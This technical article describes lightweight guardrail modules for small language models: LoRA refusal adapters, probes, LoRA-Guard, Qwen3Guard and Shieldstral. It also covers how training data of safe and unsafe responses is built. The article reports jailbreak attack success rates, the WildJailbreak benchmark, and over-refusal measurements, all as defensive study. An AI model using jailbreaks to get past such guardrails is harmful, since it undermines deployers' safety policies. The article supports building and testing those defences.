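# Lightweight guardrail modules for refusing disallowed requests in small language models

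## Small language models, refusal and adapters

A guardrail module is a small set of weights that a developer trains separately and attaches to a language model so that the model refuses requests its deployer disallows. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The deployer is whoever offers the model to users, such as a bank or the maker of a phone app. On a small language model, the module is usually a low-rank adapter with a few million weights. The weights of the original model, called the base model, don't change.

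### What counts as small

A small language model has roughly 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, surveyed 70 models in this range, which suits devices from smartwatches to tablets. They stopped at 5 billion because models of 7 billion still ran mostly in the cloud in September 2024, and they noted that the limit could change as devices gained memory. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. This difference matters for guardrails because much of the published work uses models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and findings at that size may not hold at 1 billion.

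Developers can fine-tune small models on a desktop graphics card and then run them on phones and laptops, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. To save memory, they usually quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Meta released the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 to run on devices like these.

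Parameter count is becoming a less reliable guide to which models fit on a phone. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model is kept in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Performance also varies between phones. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) reports measurements of models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters on four phones. The same model ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another, and 76 of the 364 configurations did not run at all. A safety check that runs quickly on a flagship phone may therefore be impractical on a budget phone.

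### Refusal and its vocabulary

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. For example, a bank might allow its assistant to explain financial products but not to give personal investment advice. "Which of these two funds should I put my savings in?" would then be a disallowed request. "What is the difference between these two funds?" would be a benign look-alike, because it has the same topic and similar wording but the bank wants the model to answer it.

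Over-refusal is the refusal of a permitted request, such as the question about the difference between the funds. It needs its own measure because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on disallowed requests. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on only disallowed requests and safe responses. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3. The researchers read the outputs of models trained this way and found that they often refused harmless instructions.

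A jailbreak is a disallowed request worded to get past a model's refusal training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of disallowed requests, whether jailbreaks or plain questions, that a model answers instead of refusing. The ASR depends on how responses are judged. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, counts a response as a refusal if its first 600 characters contain one of 24 phrases such as "I cannot". Other researchers use a classifier, a model trained to label responses as safe or unsafe. A rambling, off-topic reply with no refusal phrase raises the ASR under the phrase rule, but a classifier would probably label it safe.

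Papers on this topic use "compliant" in conflicting ways, so the same refusal can count as compliant in one paper and non-compliant in another. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, call a response compliant when it obeys the safety policy. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), "harmful compliance" means that the model obeyed a user's harmful request. The terms "safe response", for one that follows the deployer's policy, and "unsafe response", for one that supplies what the policy disallows, avoid this ambiguity. A safe response to a disallowed request can include more than a refusal. In *CLEAR* (2026), which pairs an adapter with a gate that sets how strongly the adapter acts, the training responses also include redirection and high-level safety guidance.

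### How well small models refuse without a module

Most available small models have already had some refusal training. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, first posted in 2025, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works in 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, each with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They asked every model 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories, using 12 methods, including asking directly. A classifier with 13 billion parameters judged the responses. Its developers had found that it agreed with human judges about 93% of the time.

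Most of the models did poorly, with 36 of the 59 (61.0%) averaging an ASR above 0.4 across the 12 methods. More worrying for an ordinary deployer, 37.3% of the models answered more than half of the questions when asked directly. The Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 models did better, with average ASRs between 0.2 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues also gave two larger models the same tests for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | ASR, direct questions | ASR, average of 12 methods |
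|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.214 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.271 | 0.393 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 3.8 billion | 0.143 | 0.330 |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 0.757 | 0.680 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr | 1.6 billion | 0.614 | 0.633 |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 12 billion | 0.186 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.229 | 0.405 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.200 | 0.406 |

Across all 59 small models, the rank correlation between size and average attack success rate (ASR) was only +0.11, statistically no different from zero. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters had almost the same ASR, both on direct questions and on the average that includes jailbreaks. The StableLM models differed more on direct questions, where the two 1.6-billion-parameter models had three to four times the ASR of the 12-billion-parameter model, but most of that gap disappeared when jailbreaks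 were included in the average.

Training history explains more. MiniCPM-2B had an ASR of 0.186 on direct questions after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.457 in the version that was further trained on preference pairs (one prompt with a preferred and a rejected response). Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairs rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few safety examples. They found that training data also mattered for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an average ASR of 0.289, while two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, distilled from the same teacher family but with explicit safety reasoning in their training data, averaged 0.067 and 0.016. Evidently 1.5 billion parameters were enough to learn refusal, although ASR does not measure how many permitted requests a model also refuses. The comparisons are also mostly observational,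 because developers seldom publish their full training recipes and models from one family can differ in several ways at once.

Some of the low attack success rates have little to do with refusal. MobiLlama-0.5B answered 53% of the direct questions but only 1.4% of those posed through a multi-turn jailbreak. Wang and colleagues attributed such gaps to weak comprehension, with the models losing track of the request and producing irrelevant text that the classifier labelled safe. Average attack success rates also varied by category, from at least 0.5 for categories such as fraud and illegal activity to below 0.35 for hate speech and health consultation. Each category had only five questions, so only the broad split between high and low rates is reliable.

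Small models on phones also lack the protections of cloud services, where a provider can run heavy content filters and trace misuse through its logs. Wang and colleagues recommend that providers build a "safety adapter" that they can tune without retraining the whole model.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give, adjusting the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which requires far fewer computing resources. They hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to express with far fewer numbers than the model has weights.

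Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Let W be one of them, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is far smaller than d or k; values of 16 or 32 are common in work on refusal. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

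A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r × (d + k) weights, whereas full fine-tuning would change all d × k. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 16 layers with a width of 2048, according to its configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information across tokens using four projection matrices. The key and value projections are narrower than the other two, with 8 heads of width 64, or 512 in total.

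| Matrix | Shape | Adapter weights at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 2048 × 2048 | 65,536 |
| Key projection | 512 × 2048 | 40,960 |
| Value projection | 512 × 2048 | 40,960 |
| Output projection | 2048 × 2048 | 65,536 |
| One layer | | 212,992 |
| All 16 layers | | 3,407,872 |

The full model has 1.23 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, so the adapter adds about 0.3%. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up about 7 MB and the model roughly 2.5 GB. Paramkusham used the same setup, rank-16 adapters on the four attention projections, for three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. Those adapters had between 3.4 and 6.4 million weights, and training one for either of the 1-billion-parameter models took about 6 GB of graphics memory, which a consumer card can supply.

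After training, the developer can compute W′ and store it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the update recovers the old weights. The developer can also keep the adapter separate and add its contribution while the model runs. This takes some extra computation, but it lets the device switch the adapter off or adjust its strength with a gate.

### Why keep refusal in a separate part

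The simplest reason to use adapters instead of full copies of a model is that they take less storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take 35 TB as full copies but about 354 GB as one shared model with 100 adapters. Storage is more limited on a phone, where about 360 adapters of 7 MB each fit in the space of one extra copy of Llama 3.2 1B.

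Adapters' small storage size matters more when policies vary. A commercial service may need different rules for users of different ages or in different countries, and Pathmanathan and Huang point out that n separate policies, each on or off, make 2ⁿ combinations. Training a model for each soon becomes impractical. Writing the rules into every prompt avoids the extra models but adds computation. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this approach took an average of 2,082 tokens per request, against 577 for their own method, a network that generates a LoRA adapter for whichever policies apply. With all policies on, their method raised the share of responses judged safe from 0.708 to 0.901 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 0.800 to 0.976 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Switching policies off worked less well. Adapters of this kind do not readily remove refusals the base model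 has already learned, so the model stayed largely safe in categories such as violence.

A separate module is also easier to update. Testers keep finding new jailbreaks, and each round of testing supplies new training examples. Mou and colleagues simulated this cycle by dividing 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and adding one group at a time to a LoRA adapter's training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%, while the MMLU score fell only from 70.4 to 69.8. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether a 1-billion-parameter model could go through repeated updates with so little loss in performance.

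An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so each new version of the model needs a new adapter. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a toolkit for app developers, let them attach LoRA adapters of about 160 MB to the language model built into Apple's devices, and it listed adherence to a specific policy among the reasons to do so. Developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the system model. Later, a reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* announced that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. Deployers can rule out such a loss of support only if they control the base model.

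## Choosing between a detector and a refusal adapter

A guardrail module can be a detector or a refusal adapter. A detector labels each request as safe or unsafe, and the app blocks unsafe requests and shows a fixed message. A refusal adapter changes what the base model writes, so that the model itself refuses. A developer can also combine the two, using the detector to decide when the adapter acts. This choice comes first because it determines the training data, which is labels for a detector and written responses for a refusal adapter.

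### One request, step by step

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on Llama 3.2 1B. A customer pastes in descriptions of two funds and asks which one to put their savings in. The prompt is 500 tokens long, and the bank does not allow the model to answer it.

If the detector is a separate guard model, the app sends it the prompt first. The guard reads all 500 tokens, and if it outputs "unsafe", the app shows a fixed message without running the base model. The phone has to hold both models in memory, and the base model can't start on a permitted request until the guard finishes.

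A LoRA detector uses the base model both to classify the prompt and to answer it. The app switches the adapter on, runs the prompt through the model and reads the label from a small extra output layer. If the request is permitted, the app switches the adapter off and runs the prompt through the model again to write the answer.

A probe is simpler. It is a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the base model's internal state, which in this model is 2,048 numbers at each token. The base model processes the prompt once, as it would anyway, and the app uses the probe's score to decide whether to let the model continue.

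With a refusal adapter, the model writes the refusal itself, without a separate blocking step. It processes the prompt once with the adapter active and writes something like "I can't recommend a fund, but I can explain how they differ." The phone takes time to generate each token of that reply, whereas a fixed message requires no generation.

If the developer combines a probe with a refusal adapter, the probe classifies the prompt with the adapter off. If the probe flags the request, the app switches the adapter on and runs the prompt through the model again, so only flagged requests need a second pass.

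The estimates below are for a permitted request with a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer, where the detector checks only the prompt. They assume 16 bits per weight and computation proportional to weights times tokens, and they exclude any instructions the guard needs.

| Design | Added memory | Added computation | Reply to a disallowed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | about 35% | Fixed message |
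| LoRA detector | 7 MB | about 70% | Fixed message |
| Probe | under 0.1 MB | almost none | Fixed message |
| Refusal adapter, merged | none | none | Written by the model |
| Refusal adapter, kept separate | 7 MB | about 0.3% | Written by the model |
| Probe with refusal adapter | 7 MB | almost none | Written by the model after a second pass |

The LoRA detector needs about twice the computation of the separate guard but less than a hundredth of its memory. The extra wait is shorter than the computation figures suggest, because a phone processes the tokens of a prompt together but writes an answer one token at a time. A second pass over the prompt usually takes much less time than writing the answer. If the detector also checks responses, it has to read both the prompt and the response, and the app must either hold the response back until the check is finished or show text that it may have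 to withdraw.

### LoRA-Guard

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LoRA detector for use on phones. The paper notes that a chat model and a guard model need much the same understanding of language, so storing both wastes memory.

Their design splits a language model into three parts. An embedding φ turns the tokens x into vectors, a stack of layers f turns the vectors into internal states, and an output layer h turns those states into scores. The two paths are

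chat path: h_chat(f(φ(x)))

guard path: h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

where f′ is the same stack of layers with the adapter switched on. The chat path contains no trace of the adapter, so the model's answers to requests that pass the check are exactly what they were before. The guard's output layer gives one score for safe or unsafe and one for each of 14 categories of harm.

Elesedy and colleagues trained the guard path on BeaverTails-30k, a set of about 30,000 prompt-response pairs. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, wrote the responses, and crowdworkers marked the categories of harm in each pair. A pair with any mark counted as unsafe. Training adjusted only the adapter and the new output layer. Half the loss came from the safe-or-unsafe score and half from the categories. The adapter has rank 32 and covers only the query and key projections. On Llama 3.2 1B it has 3.4 million weights,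 as many as a rank-16 adapter on all four attention projections. The output layer adds about 29,000.

A detector's recall is the share of unsafe examples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe examples that the detector flags, and it corresponds to over-refusal. The table compares LoRA-Guard with Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate guard model, on BeaverTails and on two datasets that LoRA-Guard was not trained on.

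| Detector | Added weights | BeaverTails F1 | FPR | OpenAI Moderation F1 | FPR | ToxicChat F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 3B | 9 million | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
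| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

LoRA-Guard had an advantage on BeaverTails because its training examples came from the same collection as the test. It flagged about half of the safe OpenAI Moderation prompts. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails, which has a low threshold for labeling content unsafe, and suggest training on a custom dataset. Every detector in the table did poorly on ToxicChat, which contains conversations from a public chatbot demo. Encouragingly for small models, the 1-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one on the first two datasets, so training data seems to have mattered more than size.

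The category scores are less dependable. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.87 for privacy violations but 0.27 for terrorism and organized crime and 0.17 for misinformation. An app that chooses its fixed message by category would often choose the wrong one.

Elesedy and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Asking Llama 3.2 1B whether an exchange was harmful gave a false-positive rate of 0.78, partly because 45% of its replies were neither yes nor no and the researchers counted those as "unsafe". Training only the output layer, without the adapter, worked far better, with an F1 of 0.83. Its false-positive rate was 0.38, against 0.16 with the adapter, but it also caught more of the unsafe examples (0.91 against 0.85), so part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold.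 Across all thresholds the gap was small, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 without the adapter and 0.94 with it. A detector in which only the output layer is trained is a probe, and it does not need a second pass.

### Reusing the first pass

LoRA requires the second pass because the adapter changes the model's internal states. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so an adapter in the first layer affects every later layer. The guard path and the chat path therefore produce different internal states for the same text. Their key-value caches, which store results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to reprocess the conversation for each new one, also differ. The chat path cannot continue from a cache that the guard path has filled.

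A detector that reads the internal states without altering them avoids this problem. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared three such detectors in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. The simplest was a probe on one layer, which they chose by trying several. The second was a bypass network, a chain of narrow layers that runs beside the base model and reads its states at every layer. The third was a side network, a miniature language model that also reads every layer. Its internal states are one-sixteenth as wide as the base model's, and it has half as many attention heads.

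The researchers trained and tested each detector on four datasets. ToxiGen contains subtle hate speech, AEGIS2.0 contains unsafe prompts, BeaverTails contains unsafe responses, and SummEdits contains summaries that may contradict the document they summarize. For comparison, they also trained two kinds of separate guard. One was about the size of the side network, and the other was a full copy of the base model with a LoRA adapter.

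They scored the detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe example a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model:

| Detector | Extra computation | ToxiGen | AEGIS2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
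|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.00% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Bypass network | 0.18% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Side network | 0.77% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 25 million parameters | similar to side network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network matched or beat the full-size guard on all four datasets. With Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B as base models, it fell slightly behind, by 0.01 on the first three datasets and by 0.02 to 0.04 on SummEdits. Measured time rose by about 5%, more than expected from the number of operations, and the researchers had not optimized the code for speed.

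For a module that refuses requests, the AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails results matter most, and the side network has only a modest advantage on them. It scored 0.93 on both, against 0.90 for the separate 25-million-parameter guard, which has no access to the base model's internal states. The side network's large gain, from 0.61 to 0.88, was in spotting false summaries. The probe did as well as the guard on AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails with almost no overhead, although its BeaverTails score fell to 0.85 on Mistral-7B.

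The side network also takes much more work to train than a probe. Krishna and colleagues first had to train it to imitate the base model, which took one and a half to two days on eight data-center graphics cards, before training it to classify. A probe doesn't need this imitation step. Both detectors depend on the base model's internal states, so fine-tuning the base model later can make either one fail.

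All the base models in this experiment had at least 7 billion parameters, and the states of a 1-billion-parameter model may carry less information about safety. The nearest evidence at that size comes from LoRA-Guard. Training it without its adapter reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.03 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.02 on the 8-billion-parameter one, so by that measure a probe on a small model is only slightly worse than the version with the adapter.

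### Small guards that run as separate models

A separate guard takes more memory, but it works with any base model, so it keeps working when the base model changes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 1.19 million labelled examples. The guards label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content that some deployers would allow and others would not. The team trained stricter and looser models and gave this label to the examples on which the models disagreed. Deployers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

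The smallest guard averaged an F1 of 88.1 out of 100 on seven English prompt benchmarks and 82.0 on seven response benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter guard, with about thirteen times as many parameters, scored only about two points higher, at 90.0 and 83.9. These averages use the better of two modes, strict or loose, for each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the small guard's prompt average is about 84.7 in either mode, slightly below the 85.8 and 87.0 in the report for two older guards with 7 billion parameters. The right mode depends on the policy. On the strict Aegis benchmark, the small guard scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. On the more permissive OpenAI Moderation set, it scored 66.5 in strict mode and 77.6 in loose mode.

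A streaming version checks each token of a response as it appears, using small classification layers on top of its own Qwen3 model. At 0.6 billion parameters, it averaged 86.3 on prompts and 79.2 on responses. In about 86% of test responses that turned unsafe partway through, the streaming guard raised its first flag within the sentence that human annotators had marked. An app can therefore stop an unsafe answer early instead of holding back every answer until it is complete.

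Qwen3Guard's categories are fixed, and none of them covers personal investment advice. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral AI, takes the policy as a question instead. The bank could ask, "Does this message request personal investment advice?" The guard reads the question and the message in one pass, and the app compares its scores for the words "yes" and "no":

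s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If s is above 0.5, the message breaks the policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, equal to that of a guard with 20 billion parameters. That average covers a different set of benchmarks, including multilingual ones, so it does not show that Shieldstral is worse than Qwen3Guard.

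To test Shieldstral on new policies, Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 categories that differed from those in training and paired each with a similar one, such as physical violence with kidnapping. Shieldstral distinguished between them with an F1 of 91.3%. In an ablation on a separate validation set, training on public datasets alone gave 61.1%, adding 4.4 million generated examples of easily confused categories raised it to 84.4%, and merging several trained versions brought it to 88.7%. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. However, all 52 test categories were types of harm, so the bank would need to test a business rule like its own. Memory is also an obstacle. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* recommends the guard for a single graphics card with 16 GB, and on a phone it would take up more memory than a 1-billion-parameter assistant.

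*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt filter designed for phones. The filter is a fine-tuned version of ELECTRA, a compact network that classifies text and cannot chat, and it decides whether a prompt should get an answer. Fine-tuning took at most half an hour on one 24 GB GPU. The filter classified 97.75% of prompts correctly on the paper's own balanced test set and took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones, including a Samsung S21 from 2021.

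Nakka and colleagues put the filter in front of seven small models they had quantized. Three of them, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5, answered more than 80% of harmful requests when asked directly. The filter cut unsafe responses by at least 87% on average. Both test sets contained only harmful instructions, so the result doesn't measure how the filter handles benign requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers were also concerned about downloaded models that someone has tampered with so that they turn unsafe once quantized. Unlike a probe, a separate filter does not rely on such a model's internal states.

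### Newer adapters, and one that lost a label

Later work has kept LoRA-Guard's frozen base model and changed what the adapter computes. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which adds 32 learned tokens to the end of each prompt. During training, a larger reasoning process supplies a harmless reading of the prompt, a harmful reading and a comparison of the two, and the tokens come to encode a compressed form of each. The detector can then use the tokens in one pass without writing out any reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B and a data-center graphics card, it took 70 milliseconds to reach a verdict and 505 to add a final label with the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. The model that writes out its reasoning took 9.8 seconds for the full output.

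LR-GUARD and Qwen3Guard 0.6B share three prompt benchmarks. The ranges in the middle column come from versions of LR-GUARD trained on one of the other two datasets.

| Benchmark | LR-GUARD 8B, trained on the same dataset | LR-GUARD 8B, trained on another dataset | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, better mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 79.4–82.3 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 73.8–82.9 | 87.7 |
| ToxicChat | 83.7 | 69.3–70.4 | 77.7 |

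A detector adapter on a model 13 times larger won when its training data matched the test data and lost otherwise. This agrees with LoRA-Guard's results on unfamiliar datasets. Deployers with good examples of their own policy have reason to train an adapter, while those without them will probably do better with a ready-made guard.

Training an adapter can also remove something the original model did. Jha (2026), in *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 0.6B with LoRA on 11,272 examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. On a test of 2,275 items, recall rose from 0.715 to 0.793, while the false-positive rate barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.086. But the original guard had labelled 122 items "controversial", and the new one labelled none. An app's setting to allow controversial content would still appear but have no effect.

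Jha trained two other versions, one that adapted only the attention layers and one that adapted every type of layer, and both also lost the label. This suggests that the two-valued training labels were the cause, though training with three-valued labels would test this directly. Counting how often each label appears before and after training takes minutes and would have caught the fault.

### Which design fits which deployment

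A detector suits a deployer who wants to log a score for each request or adjust the refusal threshold without retraining. Permitted requests that pass the check get the base model's usual answer. A refusal adapter has no threshold to set, and because it is active on every request, it can refuse permitted requests or make the answers to them worse.

False positives are the main argument against relying on a detector alone. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests to the bank are disallowed. LoRA-Guard's BeaverTails figures for the 1-billion-parameter model are a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.16. At those rates, the detector would catch 17 of the 20 disallowed requests and block about 157 permitted ones, so about nine in ten requests that received the fixed message would be ones the bank allows. A higher threshold would block fewer permitted requests but let more disallowed ones through.

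Using the detector to switch on a refusal adapter makes these mistakes less serious. A customer whose question is wrongly flagged still gets a reply from the model, and may get a proper answer if the adapter is well trained. The adapter also stays off for most ordinary requests, because the detector doesn't flag them. *CLEAR* and the second half of Krishna and colleagues' paper take a similar approach. However, both modules must be trained and tested.

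A refusal adapter alone is the better choice when the content of the reply matters, for instance when the model should refuse one part of a request and answer the rest. It also suits a developer who distributes model weights but does not control the app, because a merged adapter is part of the weights, while a detector works only if the app runs it.

A probe is the sensible detector to try first on a small model, since it adds almost no compute or memory and needs only labelled examples to train. If it blocks too many permitted requests, a LoRA detector may do better, but it needs a few more megabytes and a second pass over the prompt. A separate guard is worth the extra memory when one check has to serve several base models, when the base model changes often, or when the deployer can't access the base model's internal states. For policies that change from week to week, a guard like Shieldstral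 avoids retraining, provided the device has room for 3 billion more parameters.

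## Writing pairs of safe and unsafe responses

A refusal adapter learns from examples, so its developer needs a set of disallowed requests with a safe response to each. Some training methods also need an unsafe response to each request. Public datasets supply both, but they cover general harms such as violence and fraud. A deployer with its own rules, like the bank that forbids personal investment advice, has to write at least part of the data.

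### Two record formats

Supervised fine-tuning uses records with a prompt and a safe response:

```
{
  "prompt": "Which of these two funds should I put my savings in?",
  "response": "I can't recommend a fund, but I can explain how they differ."
}
```

Preference training uses preference pairs, which add a response for the model to avoid:

```
{
  "prompt": "Which of these two funds should I put my savings in?",
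  "preferred": "I can't recommend a fund, but I can explain how they differ.",
  "rejected": "Put your savings in the second fund. Its fees are lower."
}
```

Deleting the rejected response turns a preference pair into a supervised record, so a developer who collects pairs can use them for either preference or supervised training. The rejected response should be something the base model would plausibly write, because training a model to avoid text it would never produce has little benefit.

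### From a policy to a dataset

The same steps apply to a bank's business rule and to a general harm.

1. Write the policy as rules that two people would apply in the same way. "No investment advice" leaves open whether the assistant may say which fund has lower fees. "Do not recommend buying, selling or holding a particular product" settles it.

2. Collect disallowed prompts for every rule from customer logs, staff or a larger model, and vary their length and phrasing. *Safety for Whom?* describes a generator that works down from a topic to a subtopic, an aim and a type of user. It also draws a target length for each prompt, because uncontrolled generation produces too many short ones. Grammatical form matters as well. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…?") followed harmful commands ("Write a guide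 to…") more often than models trained on commands or on an even mix.

3. Obtain a safe response to each prompt, and an unsafe one if the training method needs pairs. For a business rule, the base model can usually supply the unsafe response, since nobody has trained it to refuse such requests.

4. Check every response with a judge. A ready-made guard model works only for the harms in its categories. The election category of Llama Guard 3, for example, covers false information about how elections work but not targeted political persuasion, as *Safety for Whom?* points out. For other rules, the developer can give a larger model the text of the policy and compare a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

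5. Remove duplicates, including paraphrases. Generated prompts often repeat one idea in different words, and if one version ends up in the training set and another in the test set, the test score will be too high.

6. Hold out whole categories for testing. With a random split, the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. The bank could instead train on questions about funds and shares and test on questions about pensions. If the adapter refuses the first kind but answers the second, it has learned the vocabulary of the examples and not the rule.

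### Datasets labelled by people

HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 160,000 samples in two parts, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers talked with models and selected the more helpful responses. For the harmlessness part, they tried to draw out harmful responses and selected the more harmful ones. A developer should therefore check which response in the files is marked as preferred.

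Even when a pair is labelled correctly, the less harmful response may not be a refusal. It can be evasive or a milder unsafe answer. Bianchi and colleagues judged HH-RLHF unsuitable for teaching refusal because many of its responses to malicious questions were generic and gave no reasonable refusal. One adapter trained on HH-RLHF's preferred responses made its base model less safe.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that avoids part of this problem. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt-response pairs, each with safety labels covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Because the labels apply to single responses, a developer can discard preference pairs in which both responses are unsafe. The dataset also includes 166,800 preference judgments, some with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness and others with one overall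 choice. The harmlessness rating is the one to use for refusal training, since the more helpful response to a disallowed request may be the unsafe one. Llama-family models generated all the responses, so a response labelled safe is not necessarily a well-worded refusal.

BeaverTails, the training set for LoRA-Guard, comes from a related project. The dataset has a low threshold for labelling content unsafe, so a developer who keeps only the responses labelled safe would lose some usable ones but let fewer unsafe ones through.

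### Synthetic data

WildJailbreak is a synthetic dataset of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks modelled on tactics that people have used against real chatbots. SafeChain pairs 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts with responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 685 billion parameters. Responses from a much stronger model are evidently not always good training data for a small one. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained several small models on SafeChain for comparison with its own method. After this training, the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen3 0.6B on the StrongReject test rose from 66.5% to 72.8%, and the model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 45.0 to 39.9.

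WildJailbreak is also used as a benchmark. Its test contains the same style of jailbreak as its training prompts, so for an adapter trained on those prompts, a low ASR on this test is weaker evidence of robustness than a low ASR on an unrelated one.

When a company sets its own rules, the usual obstacle is a shortage of prompts that break them. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) generates such prompts from harmless ones. One of its examples is a customer chatbot that must never give financial advice. One language model, the generator, receives real, harmless customer queries and a written definition of the rule, and writes queries that break it. A second model, the discriminator, sees one real and one synthetic query, decides which is synthetic and explains why. An optimizer uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next batch has fewer signs of being synthetic.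 The cycle stops when further changes bring little improvement or after a set number of rounds.

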